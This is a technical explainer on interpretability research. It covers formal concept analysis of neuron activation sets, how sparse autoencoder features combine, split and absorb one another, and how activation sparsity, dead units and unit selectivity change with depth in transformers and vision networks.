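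Formal concept analysis is a branch of mathematics that arranges a yes/no table of objects and attributes into a hierarchy. Here, the objects are inputs and the attributes are units. The method alternates between two steps. The first takes a set of inputs *A* and gives *f*(*A*), the set of units that are on for every input in *A*. The second takes a set of units *M* and gives *g*(*M*), their joint set. The table below applies both steps to the eight-input example, with a threshold of zero.

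| Inputs | Units active on all of them | Joint set of these units |
|---|---|---|
| **{a}** | U1 | {a, b, c, d} |
| **{c}** | U1, U2, U3 | {c, d} |
| **{e}** | U2 | {c, d, e} |
| **{a, e}** | none | all eight inputs |
| **{f}** | none | all eight inputs |

Applying both steps to *A* gives *g*(*f*(*A*)), the closure of *A*. It is the smallest joint set that contains *A*, and applying the two steps again doesn't change it. The closure shows how finely the units can distinguish inputs. Every unit that is on for *a* is also on for *b*, *c* and *d*, so no joint set contains *a* without the other three.

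A formal concept is a set of inputs and a set of units that determine each other: the units are exactly those that all the inputs share, and the inputs are exactly the joint set of the units. The example has four formal concepts:

- all eight inputs, with no units
- {a, b, c, d}, with U1
- {c, d, e}, with U2
- {c, d}, with all three units

Ordering the concepts by their inputs gives the concept lattice. The set of all inputs is at the top, and {c, d} is at the bottom. Between them are the sets of inputs that activate U1 and U2, neither of which contains the other. Moving down the lattice adds units and removes inputs.

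The lattice also shows which activations imply others. No formal concept contains U1 and U2 without U3, so every input in the sample that activates U1 and U2 also activates U3. *Topology of nerves and formal concepts* (2019) notes that the lattice shows these implications but does not always show which on/off patterns occur. Suppose a different sample has two inputs, one that activates only U1 and U2 and another that activates only U1 and U3. The lattice has a node for U1 alone because the two inputs share it, although neither activates only U1. Adding an input that activates only U1 would not change the groups of units in the lattice.

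Endres and Földiák (2008), in *Interpreting the neural code with Formal Concept Analysis*, proposed using the method on biological neurons. They used lattices to show how neural responses to many stimuli relate to one another, rather than only working out which stimulus an animal had been shown. They studied how the sparsity of the responses affects the lattice, then analysed recordings from STSa, a high-level visual area of the cortex.

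In *Conceptual Views of Neural Networks*, Hirth and Hanika (2022) applied it to the last hidden layer of image classifiers. They gave each unit two attributes, "on" and "off", which allows finer distinctions between inputs. With the "off" attributes, the closure of {a} in the eight-input table shrinks from {a, b, c, d} to {a, b}, the inputs that share a's full on/off pattern.

The lattices quickly become too large to read. For five fruit classifiers, Hirth and Hanika found 5,200 to 6,573 formal concepts with 16 units and 150,884 to 198,152 with 32 units, using only the "on" attributes. Including the "off" attributes raised the numbers to about 130,000 with 16 units and more than 3 million with 32. The maximum for 16 "on" attributes is 65,536, so about nine in ten groups of units had the same joint set as some larger group.

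The threshold also mattered. Hirth and Hanika converted activations and output weights to yes/no values, then assigned each image to the class whose weights were most similar to the image's activations. For small networks with tanh activations, which can be positive or negative, this class matched the network's own answer on 94% to 98% of images. For two large ReLU networks, it almost never matched. They attribute this partly to ReLU having no negative outputs, which makes a useful "off" attribute hard to define. The test also thresholds the weights, so it does not show that ReLU activation sets carry little information.

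### Adding units to a group

Adding a unit to a group can only shrink the joint set or leave it unchanged, so recall, the share of the concept's inputs that are in the joint set, can't rise. Precision, the share of the joint set that belongs to the concept, rises if the new unit excludes a larger share of the unwanted inputs than of the concept's inputs. As the group grows, F1 often rises at first and then falls.

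Suppose 100 of 1,000 photographs show a tench, a kind of fish. Several features are each on for 90% of the tench photographs and 30% of the others, independently of one another. The table gives the expected results.

| Features | Tench in joint set | Others in joint set | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90 | 270 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| **2** | 81 | 81 | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.62 |
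| **3** | 73 | 24 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.74 |
| **4** | 66 | 7 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.76 |
| **5** | 59 | 2 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The best group size depends on how often the features are on. If each feature is on for 40% of the tench photographs and 1% of the others, F1 drops from 0.54 with one feature to 0.28 with two. If each is on for 98% of the tench photographs and 80% of the others, F1 rises from 0.21 with one feature to 0.59 with ten, and is still rising at ten.

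Zhang and colleagues found all three patterns in trained SAEs. As group size increased, F1 typically fell in SAEs with few active features per input, peaked at an intermediate size in those with a moderate number, and rose slowly in those with many. The best group size tended to be larger in SAEs with more active features per input (rank correlation 0.76 to 0.82).

A polysemantic unit can therefore be useful in a group. The Inception v1 unit that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars can't identify cats by itself, but its joint set with a unit for animals might contain only cats. The second unit could be just as broad, as long as it doesn't also respond to cars. This doesn't show that the network uses the combination. Later layers take weighted sums of activations, not intersections of sets, and Zhang and colleagues compared joint sets only with labels.

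### Experiments on images and reviews

Zhang and colleagues trained ReLU and Top-K SAEs of many sizes and sparsity levels on artificial and real data. For each concept, they ranked the features by individual F1 and combined the top one, the top two and so on, up to 20 features for real data.

The artificial data consisted of clusters of points on a plane. One cluster was surrounded by others, so no single half-space could isolate it. In one ReLU SAE, F1 for this cluster was 0.405 with the best feature and 0.887 with seven features. A cluster at the edge needed only one feature in some SAEs, as the theorem for a single unit predicts. But in another SAE, its F1 was 0.475 with one feature and 0.996 with three. A simple concept can therefore need several features because of the boundaries an SAE happened to learn. These scores come from the best of ten training runs, which is appropriate for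 testing what is possible but overstates typical performance.

The real data covered 15 concepts. Ten were classes of photographs from the Imagenette dataset, which the vision model DINOv3 converted into vectors of 768 values. The other five were the star ratings of sentences from Yelp reviews. In a ReLU SAE with 16 times as many features as input values, using five features raised F1 for the class "tench" from 0.446 to 0.768. For sentences from one-star reviews, using three features raised it only from 0.541 to 0.590.

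Tench was the easiest class to separate. A linear classifier trained on the same vectors had an error rate of about 0.00001 on its training data, so one half-space could match the class almost perfectly, but no feature in this SAE came close. SAE training does not reward boundaries that match the classes people use.

Across all settings, 13 of the 15 concepts had their best ReLU score with several features. Some of these gains may be small or due to chance, because up to 20 group sizes were tried and only one of them was a single feature. When both kinds of SAE were compared, 12 of the 15 concepts had their best score with a single Top-K feature. Whether a Top-K feature is on depends on the scores of other features, so those features help set the boundaries of its activation set. A single Top-K feature may therefore be easier to interpret, but computing it still involves many others.

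A group can also detect a concept that was absent from SAE training. When Zhang and colleagues left out the tench photographs, the best combination of Top-K features still reached an F1 of 0.80, compared with 0.98 for a single feature when tench was included. For ReLU features, F1 fell from 0.87 to 0.74. The ReLU combination had a precision of 0.94 but a recall of only 0.61, so its tench identifications were usually right, but it missed almost two fifths of the tench. It is unclear how far this extends to other concepts, because tench is unusually easy to separate.

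### First letters in Gemma-2-2B

Zhang and colleagues also studied 36 existing SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They used a task designed by Chanin and colleagues, in which each concept covers the tokens that start with a particular letter. The inputs were 168,964 tokens of English letters, and the SAEs had between about 4,000 and 65,000 features. For each SAE and letter, they looked for features that were active on at least 70% of the letter's tokens and chose the one with the smallest activation set. That feature counted as a match if at least 70% of the tokens that activated it started with the letter.

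Only 5% of the 936 pairs of SAE and letter met this standard (9% for Top-K SAEs and 2% for ReLU SAEs). The model did represent the letters, since a linear classifier trained on its activations identified them with 95.8% accuracy. Choosing the feature with the highest F1 for each letter also gave 5%, so the result does not depend on the method of choosing the feature.

In 55% of the pairs, the feature covered nearly all of the letter's set but also many other tokens, which made its activation set 2.7 times as large. Many of the extra tokens had the letter in second place, so Zhang and colleagues describe these features as roughly "the letter near the start". Even this description is approximate. For the letter *b*, a language model wrote a rule that scored 0.93 on a balanced sample of tokens but had an F1 of only 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The rule wrongly included many tokens, and the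 balanced sample contained too few of them. Oikarinen and colleagues found the same weakness in top-and-random sampling.

The exact form of formal concept analysis works poorly on these data. It counts a feature as covering a concept only if the feature is on for every input in the concept, and large concepts almost never have such a feature. Relaxing the requirement to 70% creates another problem, because features can miss different inputs. If ten features each miss a different tenth of a concept, no input in the concept activates all ten. Zhang and colleagues took the set of inputs that activated every feature covering a letter. This set contained less than 70% of the letter in 84% of cases for Top-K SAEs and 99% for ReLU SAEs, so they used the smallest covering feature instead.

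The SAEs also rarely preserved human hierarchies. Tokens that start with *st*, for example, are a subset of those that start with *s*. Zhang and colleagues checked 58,104 such cases, mostly prefixes, and found that the feature for the smaller concept lay inside the feature for the larger one in only 0.8% of them. Both concepts had the same feature in 39% of cases, neither feature contained the other in 29%, and the larger concept had no suitable feature in the remaining 30%. One reason is that a two-letter prefix often belongs to the features of both its letters. In one SAE, the smallest feature covering *tw* was the one for *w*, not *t*.

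Features can also be nested when the concepts are not. In the artificial data, no cluster was part of another, but the joint sets for inner clusters contained 92% to 95% of their outer neighbours, while those for outer clusters contained 70% to 73% of their inner neighbours. In Gemma, nesting was a good guide to meaning only when the larger feature was selective. When the larger feature was on for less than 1% of tokens, 70% of the nested pairs passed a test of whether the smaller feature was a kind of the larger one, as CNN and Reuters are kinds of news media. When it was on for more than 10% of tokens, only 3% passed. Most nested features were inside these broad features.

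Some joint sets had a clear meaning that neither feature had alone. Zhang and colleagues examined 120 pairs of features that were on together at least five times as often as chance predicts. In 31% of them, a short rule described the joint set with an F1 above 0.7. In one pair, a feature for forms of the verb *add* and a feature for verbs of sorting and arranging overlapped on verbs meaning to add, insert, attach or delete. Rules almost never worked for the inputs that activated only one of the two features. Frequent overlap did not guarantee a shared meaning. One pair was on together 18 times as often as chance predicts, but its joint set had no recognisable pattern.

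All the Gemma results come from tokens with little context and from concepts that mostly depend on spelling, so they may not apply to topics or facts. Zhang and colleagues also set the 70% threshold by hand and added several analyses after seeing their first results.

### Feature splitting and absorption

Feature splitting occurs when a larger SAE has several narrow features in place of one broad feature in a smaller SAE. A feature for dogs might become separate features for poodles, beagles and other breeds. Ideally, the narrow activation sets don't overlap and together make up the broad one. The penalty on active features favours this split because each input then needs only one narrow feature.

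Zhang and colleagues compared a Top-K SAE with about 4,000 features to one with 65,000, both with 40 active features per input. For each letter, they looked for features in the larger SAE with at least half of their activation set inside that of the letter's feature in the smaller SAE. They typically found 579. Together, these covered 75% of the broad feature's activation set, and an average of 1.9 were active on each covered token, so the split was incomplete and the narrower features overlapped.

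Adding units to a group can't reverse a split, because a joint set contains only inputs that activate every unit in the group, whereas the original broad set is a union of narrow ones. Poodle and beagle features might never be on together, so their joint set would be empty. The lattice can't reverse a split either, because it contains only joint sets. In the eight-input table, the inputs that activate U1 or U2 are {a, b, c, d, e}, but the smallest joint set that contains them all is the whole sample. Splitting therefore produces purer units but makes the broad concept harder to find.

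Feature absorption occurs when a feature that seems to represent a broad concept is inactive on some inputs that fit the concept, and a more specific feature is active instead. In one Top-K SAE, the feature for *s* missed 682 of the test tokens that start with *s*. One other feature accounted for 306 of these misses, on tokens such as "stasis". The description "starts with *s*" would be wrong for the missed tokens, although it fits most of the tokens that activate the feature.

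Absorption in these SAEs looks more like competition between overlapping features than like a narrow concept taking over part of the broader concept that contains it, which is how researchers usually explain it. The feature that was on for "stasis" responds to the letters *st* anywhere in a token, including "isStatic", and only 56% of its activation set starts with *s*. Zhang and colleagues found 7,067 absorbing features, and none had an activation set contained in that of the broad feature whose tokens it absorbed. This is partly automatic, since an absorbing feature is by definition on for tokens where the broad feature is off. Stronger evidence is that about half of the tokens that activate the absorbing features don't start with the relevant letter.

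In Top-K SAEs, features compete directly for a fixed number of active places. With 20 places per input, the broad feature had a positive score on 85% to 96% of the tokens where a more specific feature was on and the broad one was off. The broad feature would have been on for these tokens in a ReLU SAE with the same scores, but in the Top-K SAE other features outranked it.

Allowing more active features reduces absorption but eventually makes the features too broad. Zhang and colleagues measured this in Top-K SAEs with 65,000 features. When a more specific feature was on, the letter's broad feature was also on 41% of the time with 40 active features per input, 91% with 160 and 99% with 640. At 160, most of the specific features' activations fell inside the broad feature's activation set, as a hierarchy requires. But at 640, the main feature for a letter was on for at least half of the tokens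 of about nine different letters. The same concepts can therefore appear absorbed, nested or mixed together depending on the sparsity researchers choose for the SAE.

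## How does the size of activation sets change with depth?

Activation sets do not steadily grow or shrink with depth. In an untrained ReLU network, the average unit is active for about half of all inputs at every depth. Training a transformer usually makes this share much smaller, but the layers with the smallest sets differ between models. Dead units, which never activate, follow a clearer pattern in at least some language models, where they make up most of one or more early layers.

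### Average set size and active units per input

Most published figures come from work on making networks faster. A computer can skip a unit whose output is zero, so engineers count how many units are on for an average input. As in the table with eight inputs, the same count gives the average set size. Let a layer have *n* units and the sample *N* inputs, and let $a_{ux}$ be 1 if unit *u* is on for input *x* and 0 otherwise. Then

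$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u}\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{x} a_{ux}\right) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{u} a_{ux}\right)$$

The left side averages set size over units, and the right side averages the share of active units over inputs. If 3% of a layer's units are active for an average token, the average unit in that layer is active for 3% of tokens.

The average doesn't show how much set sizes vary. If 5% of a layer's 1,000 units are on for an average input, every unit could be on for 5% of inputs, or 50 units could be on for every input while the other 950 are dead. In the second case, the on/off pattern is the same for every input, so it doesn't distinguish one input from another.

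Comparing pairs of inputs can distinguish layers that have the same average sparsity but different set sizes. If $p_u$ is the set size of unit *u* as a fraction of all inputs, two independently drawn inputs both activate it with probability $p_u^2$. The expected share of units that both inputs activate is the mean of $p_u^2$ across the layer. In a layer of 1,000 units, this share is 0.25% if every unit is on for 5% of inputs, and 5% if 50 units are always on and the rest are always off. The Jaccard similarity between the two inputs' active units is about 0.03 in the first case and 1 in the second. Since the variance of $p_u$ is the mean of its squares minus the square of its mean, it can be calculated from the layer's average sparsity and the expected share of units that both inputs activate.

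A simpler correction uses the number of dead units. If a share *d* of a layer's units is dead, the average set size of the remaining units is the layer's average divided by 1 − *d*. For example, if a layer's average is 5% and half of its units are dead, the average for the remaining units is 10%.

### Untrained networks

Random weights provide a baseline for judging the effect of training. In a wide ReLU layer with zero biases and weights drawn symmetrically around zero, any given input activates about half of the units. This is because reversing the sign of a unit's weights reverses the sign of its weighted sum, and both versions of the unit are equally likely. The average activation set therefore contains about half of the inputs, regardless of the layer's depth.

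The individual sets still change with depth, because a random ReLU layer makes different inputs more alike. Cho and Saul worked out the effect in 2009 for weights from a normal distribution. If θ is the angle between two input vectors, the angle θ′ between the layer's outputs satisfies

$$\cos\theta' = \frac{\sin\theta + (\pi - \theta)\cos\theta}{\pi}$$

Two inputs that start at right angles are about 71° apart after one layer, 60° after two and 53° after three. The smaller the angle θ between two inputs, the more likely a random unit is to be on for both or off for both. The probability that it is on for both is (π − θ)/2π, which is a quarter at 90° and approaches a half as θ approaches zero. This probability is also the mean of $p_u^2$, so it gives the spread of the set sizes. The table applies the formulas to a large sample of inputs that all start at right angles to one another.

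| Layer | Angle between its inputs | Average set size | Standard deviation of set sizes | Units on for under 5% or over 95% of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 90° | 50% | 0 points | 0% |
| **2** | 71° | 50% | 23 points | 2% |
| **3** | 60° | 50% | 29 points | 10% |
| **4** | 53° | 50% | 32 points | 18% |
| **10** | 31° | 50% | 40 points | 50% |

By layer 10, half of the units are on for nearly every input or almost none, although the average size of the activation sets has not changed. A study that finds many dead or always-on units in the deep layers of a trained network therefore has to show that training caused them.

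Real transformers also have attention, normalisation and connections that carry each block's input past it, so these exact numbers don't apply to them, but the average does. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) found that about 50% of the MLP units in T5-Base, a language model with 12 encoder and 12 decoder layers, were on at the start of training.

There is also some evidence that set sizes vary more in deeper layers. Wild and Anderson (2024), in *Uncovering Layer-Dependent Activation Sparsity Patterns in ReLU Transformers*, studied a six-layer language model with 32,768 units in each layer. In the first batch of training, 3.0% of the units in the first layer stayed off for all 8,192 tokens. This share rose with every layer and reached 12.5% in the sixth. Wild and Anderson conclude that even a random network shifts the inputs to later layers in a way that makes those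 layers sparser. But if the inputs became more similar to each other with depth, the same figures would appear without any fall in the average set size. There would also be more units that are always on, but Wild and Anderson did not count these.

### Average set size in trained transformers

Li and colleagues counted a unit as on if its activation was above zero. By the end of training, the average set size in T5-Base had fallen from about 50% to 2.7%, and the sizes for its 24 layers ranged from 1.1% to 12.0%. They also replaced the GELU units with ReLU in ViT, a transformer that treats an image as a sequence of patches, and saw a similar fall during training. The average set size was almost the same on new data as on the training data, so the small sets do not come from memorised examples.

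A more recent design gives different results. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026), Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues at Sakana AI and NVIDIA trained models with gated MLPs that use ReLU in the gate, so a hidden value is exactly zero whenever its gate is closed. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model has 28 layers with 5,632 units each. They trained several versions with different penalties on the absolute size of the hidden values, then measured three of these versions layer by layer.

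In *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained several vision transformers, including Swin-B, which has 24 MLP layers. Szatkowski and colleagues examined LLaDA-8B, which writes a whole passage at once and refines it in repeated passes. LLaDA's units have no exact off state, so the team used its threshold based on each layer's total activation.

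| Model | Small average sets | Large average sets |
|---|---|---|
| **T5-Base and ViT** (Li and colleagues) | middle layers | first few and last few layers |
| **Six-layer model** (Wild and Anderson) | layers 5 and 6 | layers 2 to 4 |
| **1.5B model, no penalty** (Cetin and colleagues) | first few layers | around layer 13 |
| **1.5B model, recommended penalty** (Cetin and colleagues) | first two layers | around layer 6 |
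| **1.5B model, strongest penalty** (Cetin and colleagues) | first layer | around layer 2, and the last layer |
| **Swin-B** (Peng and colleagues) | deeper half | earlier half |
| **LLaDA-8B** (Szatkowski and colleagues) | first and last layers | middle layers |

No single trend fits these results. T5-Base and LLaDA-8B show opposite patterns across layers, although the difference in thresholds could partly explain this. Szatkowski and colleagues also measured Qwen3-30B-A3B, which splits each MLP into 128 smaller networks called experts and uses eight of them for each token. Its average sparsity was roughly constant across layers, but some experts within a layer were much sparser than others.

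The best evidence for a common pattern across depth comes from ReLU models that generate text from left to right. In both the six-layer model and the 1.5B model without the strongest penalty, average set size rises over the early layers and then falls. T5's decoder also generates text from left to right, but its first layers are among the densest.

The three versions of the 1.5B model share an architecture and a dataset, so their results are the most useful for judging the role of depth. Without a penalty, an average token activates 911 units per layer, or 16%. (The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", but its figures imply 84%.) The recommended penalty reduces the number to 29 units, or 0.5%, and moves the peak in active units from the middle of the network to the first quarter. The strongest penalty reduces the average to less than one unit per layer and produces a second peak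 in the last layer. Therefore, even within one architecture, a layer's position doesn't determine the size of its activation sets.

The number of active units also varies widely between tokens. In the 1.5B model, the token that activates the most units in a layer often activates more than ten times as many as the average token. Fragments of web links and of contractions (such as "doesn"), after which the next token is easy to predict, activate few units. Place names, names of substances and the first few tokens of any text activate many. A sample of short texts would therefore give larger average sets than a sample of long ones.

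### Dead units in early layers

The average set sizes in Wild and Anderson's model vary by less than a factor of three, from 2.6% to 7.1%. The layers differ much more when dead units are excluded. The table counts a unit as live if it activates at least once in 8,192 tokens. The column for live units divides the average set size by the share of units that are live. The last column covers only the units that activate at least once in a 512-token sequence, and gives the percentage of that sequence's tokens that activate the median unit.

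| Layer | Average set size | Live units | Average set size of live units | Median unit within a sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 4.1% | 13.3% | 31% | 13.5% |
| **2** | 6.8% | 79.3% | 8.6% | 1.7% |
| **3** | 7.1% | 71.0% | 10% | 1.6% |
| **4** | 6.4% | 73.0% | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| **5** | 2.6% | 86.1% | 3.0% | 0.5% |
| **6** | 3.0% | 95.6% | 3.1% | 0.6% |

The first and last layers have similar averages, but the first layer has few live units with large activation sets, while almost every unit in the last layer is live and the typical set is tiny. Some of the first layer's units are almost always on. Of those that come on in a sequence, a tenth are on for about 95% of its tokens.

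Wild and Anderson suggest that the first layer carries information mainly in how strongly its units activate, and the last layers mainly in which units activate. If they are right, activation sets miss more of what the first layer does than of what the last layers do. But they base this on frequencies alone and did not test how much activation strength matters to later layers.

More units would come on in a larger sample, mostly in the later layers. Going from 512 tokens to 8,192 raises the share of units that come on from 58.0% to 95.6% in the last layer, but only from 12.2% to 13.3% in the first. The remaining units in the first layer are therefore probably dead rather than rarely active. Wild and Anderson also tested whether the model needed its inactive units. At step 50,000 of a million, they permanently switched off every unit that was off throughout the current batch, which was about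 30% of the model's units. Training then went as well as before, whereas performance collapsed when they switched off the same share at random.

Dead units can also be concentrated near the input in much larger models. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) examined OPT, a family of ReLU language models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. In some early layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the units never activated on a large and varied collection of text. Larger OPT models also had more dead units overall.

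But this is not true of every transformer. Li and colleagues ran 409,600 tokens through a trained T5-Base and found no dead units in its first encoder layer. About 93.5% of the units were on for less than 10% of tokens, a few were on for around half, and the least frequently active was on for about 0.001%. They report similar results for the other layers.

Sample size can't explain the contrast with Wild and Anderson's first layer. A unit that is on for 0.001% of tokens has about an 8% chance of being on at least once in a sample of 8,192 tokens. But 99% of the units in T5's first layer are on for more than 1% of tokens, so nearly all of them would count as live in the smaller sample. The two models differ in several other ways, including width. T5-Base has 3,072 units per layer, while Wild and Anderson's model has 32,768.

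Convolutional networks seem to have far fewer dead units than language models, since Geirhos and colleagues found less than 1% of channels dead in three ResNets. But a channel is more easily counted as live than a language-model unit, because it only has to activate at one position in one image. Their count covers whole networks, so it does not show where the dead channels are.

### Testing every possible input

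A unit that never activates on a sample of inputs could still activate on some other input. Ren and Liu (2025), in *Revisiting Transformers through the Lens of Low Entropy and Dynamic Sparsity*, removed this uncertainty by using an artificial language with only 3,125 possible texts, each five characters long and written in a five-character alphabet. They trained five-layer transformers on a sample of the texts and then ran every possible text through them.

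In the largest version, nearly 10% of the MLP units were off at every position of every text. Over 25% were on at some positions, but at no more than 5% of them. An average text activated about 15% of the units, compared with more than 40% in the smallest version, which had 32 units per layer instead of 256.

These units are dead in a stronger sense than those in OPT or Wild and Anderson's model, because no permitted input can activate them. The experiment shows that ordinary training can produce such units. We can't infer from it what share of the dead units in a large language model would stay inactive on every input, because no one can test every possible input to that model. Ren and Liu also pooled units from all layers in these figures, so the figures can't be used to compare layers.

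The timing of unit death varies between studies. In Ren and Liu's largest model, the number of dead units rose in jumps that coincided with spikes in the training loss. With plain gradient descent and momentum, the loss did not spike and the number of dead units did not rise. With RMSprop, an optimiser that scales each step by the size of recent gradients, there were more spikes and more dead units.

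Wild and Anderson saw few units turn off in the first 8,000 steps, when the learning rate was highest, but the number rose steeply afterwards. They argue that this counts against the usual explanation, that an unlucky batch turns a unit off permanently. Some units in their model also recovered. In the last layer, 12.2% of all units were off in the first batch and came on later, which is nearly every unit that began unused.

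Cetin and colleagues found dead units much earlier, within about 1,000 steps. With their recommended penalty, an average of over 30% of units did not activate for any of the roughly one million tokens in a training step. They removed almost all dead units by moving those units' gate weights slightly back towards random starting values after every step, and the average token still activated 29 units. The live units' average activation set must therefore have shrunk from at least 0.7% of tokens to about 0.5%, although the layer average was unchanged. Average accuracy on seven tasks was 46.6% with this repair and 46.2% without it, so the dead units had barely reduced accuracy.

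### Why training shrinks activation sets

Activation sets can be small even when the training data lacks structure. Li and colleagues trained ViT with random labels, with images of random pixels, and with an endless supply of random images and labels that never repeated, and sparse activations emerged each time. With completely random labels, in every layer, fewer than 10% of the units were on. Small sets therefore need not come from units detecting features that few images share, such as what photographs of tench have in common.

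They suspect the training process itself. In a simplified model, they show that the first gradient steps tend to push activations down. Peng and colleagues object that this covers only the last layer at the very start of training. They derive an equation for any ReLU MLP layer, at any point in training, which has roughly this form:

$$\text{share of units on} = \frac{\text{sensitivity of the loss to the weights}}{\lVert\text{inputs to the MLP}\rVert^2 \times (\text{gradients at the active units})^2}$$

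The numerator measures how sharply the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Training with noisy gradients tends to settle at weights where this sharpness is low. In the reported measurements, the denominator grew faster than the numerator during training, so the share of active units fell.

According to the equation, two layers with equally sensitive weights will have different average set sizes if one receives larger inputs or has larger gradients. But the equation doesn't show which quantity causes the others to change, and it doesn't require any of them to rise or fall with depth. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of why the quantities change as they do.

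### Separating depth from other causes

Measuring the effect of depth requires comparing layers that are alike in other respects, which published figures from different studies seldom allow. Peng and colleagues trained a T5-Base on a subset of the text collection that Li and colleagues used for theirs, and both teams counted non-zero activations. On average, 29.9% of the units in Peng and colleagues' model were on for a test token, about ten times the share that Li and colleagues report. So comparing an early-layer figure from one paper with a late-layer figure from another cannot reliably show a trend with depth.

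The choice of threshold can change which of two layers in a network has the larger activation sets. Suppose each layer has ten units. On a typical input, the first layer has one activation of 9 and nine of 0.1, and the second has five of 1 and five of 0. With a threshold of zero, all ten units are on in the first layer and five are on in the second. If we instead keep the largest activations until they make up 90% of the layer's total, only one unit is on in the first layer, because the 9 already exceeds 90%, and five are still on in the second. LLaDA-8B's activation sets might therefore change differently with depth if researchers measured them with a fixed threshold.

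Changing the activation function can remove the off state. When Cetin and colleagues trained their 1.5B model with SiLU instead of ReLU, all 5,632 units had non-zero values. The SiLU model's average accuracy was 47.1%, compared with 46.4% for the ReLU version without a penalty, so models of similar ability can have very different activation sets at a threshold of zero.

Activation sets can change size with depth because some networks have layers of different widths (numbers of units). Li and colleagues varied the width of T5 and found that each input activates more units in a wider layer, but a smaller share of the layer's units. The average activation set therefore shrinks as a layer gets wider. This could contribute to the small sets in the deeper half of Swin-B, since its layers become wider in stages. It can't be the whole explanation, because 18 of the 24 layers have the same width.

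Width does not explain the dead units in Wild and Anderson's first layer either. They trained a model, counted the units each layer used, and trained a new model with only that many. The new model's first layer had 7,455 units and used 1,364 of them, or 18%, compared with 22.7% in the earlier model. If the dead units had been spare capacity, the smaller model should have used nearly all of its units, but it left a similar share unused and performed substantially worse. Their main model used 13.3% of its first layer, so the exact share may differ between runs.

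The learning rate had a larger effect on the first layer, which used 37.4% of its units at a third of the standard rate and 13.3% at the standard rate. It still used the smallest share of any layer at all four rates that Wild and Anderson tried, so its rank is more reliable than the percentages, at least for their architecture and data.

The number of layers in a network affects how many units are active in each layer, separately from the layer's position. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had less than 1% of their units active, while every layer of the shallower versions had more than 1%. Cetin and colleagues made their models larger by adding layers of the same width and training on more text. The average number of active units per layer fell from 39 in the 8-layer model to 24 in the 38-layer model. Comparing layer 6 of a small model with layer 6 of a large one would mix the effects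 of network depth and layer position.

How the size of activation sets changes with depth depends partly on what the network has to learn. When Li and colleagues replaced all of ViT's training labels with random ones but kept the architecture and images the same, the first five of its 12 layers became sparser and the last seven became denser.

### Feature density in sparse autoencoders

For an SAE, researchers largely choose the average set size. A Top-K SAE with *m* features allows at most *k* to be active on each input, so the average feature is active on at most *k*/*m* of inputs. With *k* = 40, as in the SAEs in which Zhang and colleagues studied feature splitting, the limit is about 1% for 4,000 features and 0.06% for 65,000, at every layer. Depth can change only how unequal the set sizes are and how many features are dead.

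In an SAE with a ReLU encoder and a penalty on active features, the average number of active features can vary between layers just because the layers' vectors differ in length. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error plus a constant times the sum of the feature activations. If one layer's vectors are twice as long as another's but otherwise alike, the squared error is four times as large and the penalty only twice as large. The penalty is then half as large relative to the error, so more features stay active. Vectors in a transformer tend to get longer with depth, so SAEs trained with the same penalty constant at every layer could have more active features in later layers even if the content of the layers did not change. Rescaling each layer's vectors to the same average length before training removes this effect.

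## How does what units respond to change from layer to layer?

Early units in language models respond mostly to particular words and word pairs, while later units respond more often to topics and contexts. Vision networks show a similar trend, but class selectivity, a common measure of it, exaggerates how closely units match classes. It is less clear how an individual activation set changes from one layer to the next. Studies that follow SAE features across layers disagree about how many survive, partly because they define survival differently.

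### From words to topics

An MLP neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights determine what it then adds to the token's vector. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) call these the neuron's key and value. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses the same description.

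Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 ReLU neurons per layer. They picked ten random neurons in each layer and computed their activations on every prefix of every training sentence. Graduate students in language processing then read the 25 prefixes that activated each neuron most. They noted every pattern that occurred in at least three of these prefixes and labelled each pattern "shallow" if it was a recurring word or phrase, or "semantic" if it was a recurring topic.

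Shallow patterns dominated in layers 1 to 9, and semantic ones became more common in layers 10 to 16. For example, one neuron in layer 1 fired on openings that end with "substitutes", one in layer 6 fired on openings about the military that end with "base" or "bases", and one in layer 16 fired on text about television shows.

In a second test, which didn't depend on human labels, the team took 100 neurons per layer and deleted one word from each neuron's top 50 openings. Deleting the last word changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last word had less effect in the upper layers, as we would expect if neurons there depend less on the exact last word.

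The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. This is weak evidence that each neuron has its own role, since annotators in the BERT study found patterns just as often in random directions. The trend with depth might also come from the layers more than from their individual neurons. If the vectors in an early layer mostly encode the current word, any direction in that layer will pick out openings with similar endings. Repeating the test with random directions in each layer would distinguish between these explanations.

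Newer evidence suggests that training causes at least part of the trend. Heap and colleagues compared trained and random Pythia models in 2025 and found that SAE features activated on a wider variety of tokens in deeper layers, but only in the trained models.

In the upper layers, some neurons are easier to describe by the word that comes next than by the text so far. Geva and colleagues converted each neuron's outgoing weights into a ranking of next words, then compared the top word with the one that followed the text opening that activated the neuron most strongly. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10. Agreement then rose to 3.5% of neurons, which is still a small minority but far above the 0.0004% expected from random guessing. For one neuron in layer 15, the top-ranked word was "part", and "part" came next in 92% of the 50 openings that activated it most. These openings may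 have little else in common, so describing the neuron by their topic would miss the pattern. The low agreement in early layers might partly be due to the method, which assumes that all layers represent words in the same way as the output does.

### Word pairs and contexts

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) started with known properties of text and searched for the neurons that detect them. They trained classifiers to predict each property from at most *k* neurons, testing more than 100 properties in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With *k* = 1, this method identifies the single neuron that best predicts the property.

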